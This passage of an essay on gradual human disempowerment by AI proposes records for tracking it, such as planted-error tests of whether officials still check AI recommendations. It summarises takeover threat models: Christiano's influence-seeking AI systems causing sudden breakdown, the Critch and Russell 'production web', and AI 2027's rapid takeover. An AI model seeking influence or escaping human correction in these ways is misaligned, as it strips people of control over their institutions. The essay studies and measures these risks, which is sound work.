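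Influence over one kind of decision is easier to measure. An agency could record how often officials change an AI system's recommendations. If the rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the system may have improved, or officials may have stopped checking. To find out, the agency could plant ten errors among the recommendations. Catching nine would show that officials still supervise the system, while catching only one would show that their approval is a weak check on it.

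### What could still be recorded?

All these measures are more useful if someone starts them early. Patterson could recover old levels of lead from Greenland's ice, but no similar record shows how carefully an official once read a file. Anthropic's index includes a figure for February 2026, seven months before the company announced it, probably only because the company had kept its work records. A ministry that deletes old drafts and messages loses records it could have used as a baseline.

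The table lists some records that institutions could make now. Kulveit and colleagues propose the ones on company decisions and culture, and the others follow from the arguments and examples above.

| Record | What it could later show |
|---|---|
| How long officials spend on a decision, and how many planted errors they catch | Whether human approval has become a formality |
| Whether staff can run an essential service for a week without AI | Whether people could take the work back |
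| Major company decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending that nobody supervises | How much economic control people have handed over |
| The share of widely read or watched material made mainly by people | How much of the culture people still produce |
| The share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages | How much the state still depends on workers |

Testing whether a service can run without AI gives a yes-or-no result. A chart of the pension offices that passed each year might therefore be more striking than one showing a gradual decline in staff numbers, just as the chart of frozen lakes was more striking than the temperature graph. But like the lake chart, it might mislead readers about the pace of change, making them think the offices suddenly lost the ability to work without AI.

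Managers may also learn to satisfy a measure without preserving what it was supposed to measure. If a law requires a person to approve every loan, a bank can comply by paying someone to click "approve" 2,000 times a day without reviewing the applications.

### Stories about a slow loss

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of human influence in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, but not necessarily what they want. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make people feel informed than to inform them. Companies, voters and governments would each pursue measures that looked good, while people gradually lost the ability to understand and correct the results. He called this "going out with a whimper". In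 the other half of the essay, AI systems that seek influence eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

The slow half has no named characters or dates, and almost nothing that a reporter could photograph. Later writers made the idea a little more concrete. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate to trade faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies. Eventually these companies form a "production web" that supplies its own needs and has no economic reason to protect people. Critch later estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually give up control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That estimate is one person's judgment and doesn't make the process easier to observe.

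*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that follows a fictional AI company almost month by month, reached a much wider audience, including Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read it. But in its best-known ending, AI rapidly takes over and kills nearly everyone, so readers may learn to watch for a sudden takeover instead of a gradual loss of influence, just as a reader of Carson's fable might watch for a silent town.

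No published experiment seems to have tested how scenarios of gradual loss affect readers. Researchers often cite Christiano's essay, which shows that it has influenced specialists, but not that it has helped anyone recognize a loss of influence. A useful test would have half the participants read the scenario, then show all of them several years of records from an imaginary ministry and ask what had changed. It should also include records from a ministry where people had lost no influence, to check whether the scenario leads readers to see losses that didn't happen.

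### Would publicity distract from harm that is already happening?

A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that talk of an AI doomsday distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. The same objection applies to gradual disempowerment. It is less spectacular than a doomsday but is also a prediction, whereas people have already been wrongly accused because of computer systems and may still be waiting for compensation. News about one subject can displace news about another, as coverage of the Olympics has displaced coverage of natural disasters.

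The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in 2025, in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about survival made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

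That is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry about AI. But the researchers chose the headlines, so the experiments can't show whether one concern crowds out another when an editor has room for one story or a parliamentary committee has time for one hearing.

The conflict is smaller for measurement than for publicity, because many of the same records would help with both problems. If Australia had published how often tribunals rejected debts based on averaged income, it would have had a measure of how well people could still correct an automated system. The people receiving those debts could have used those figures immediately.
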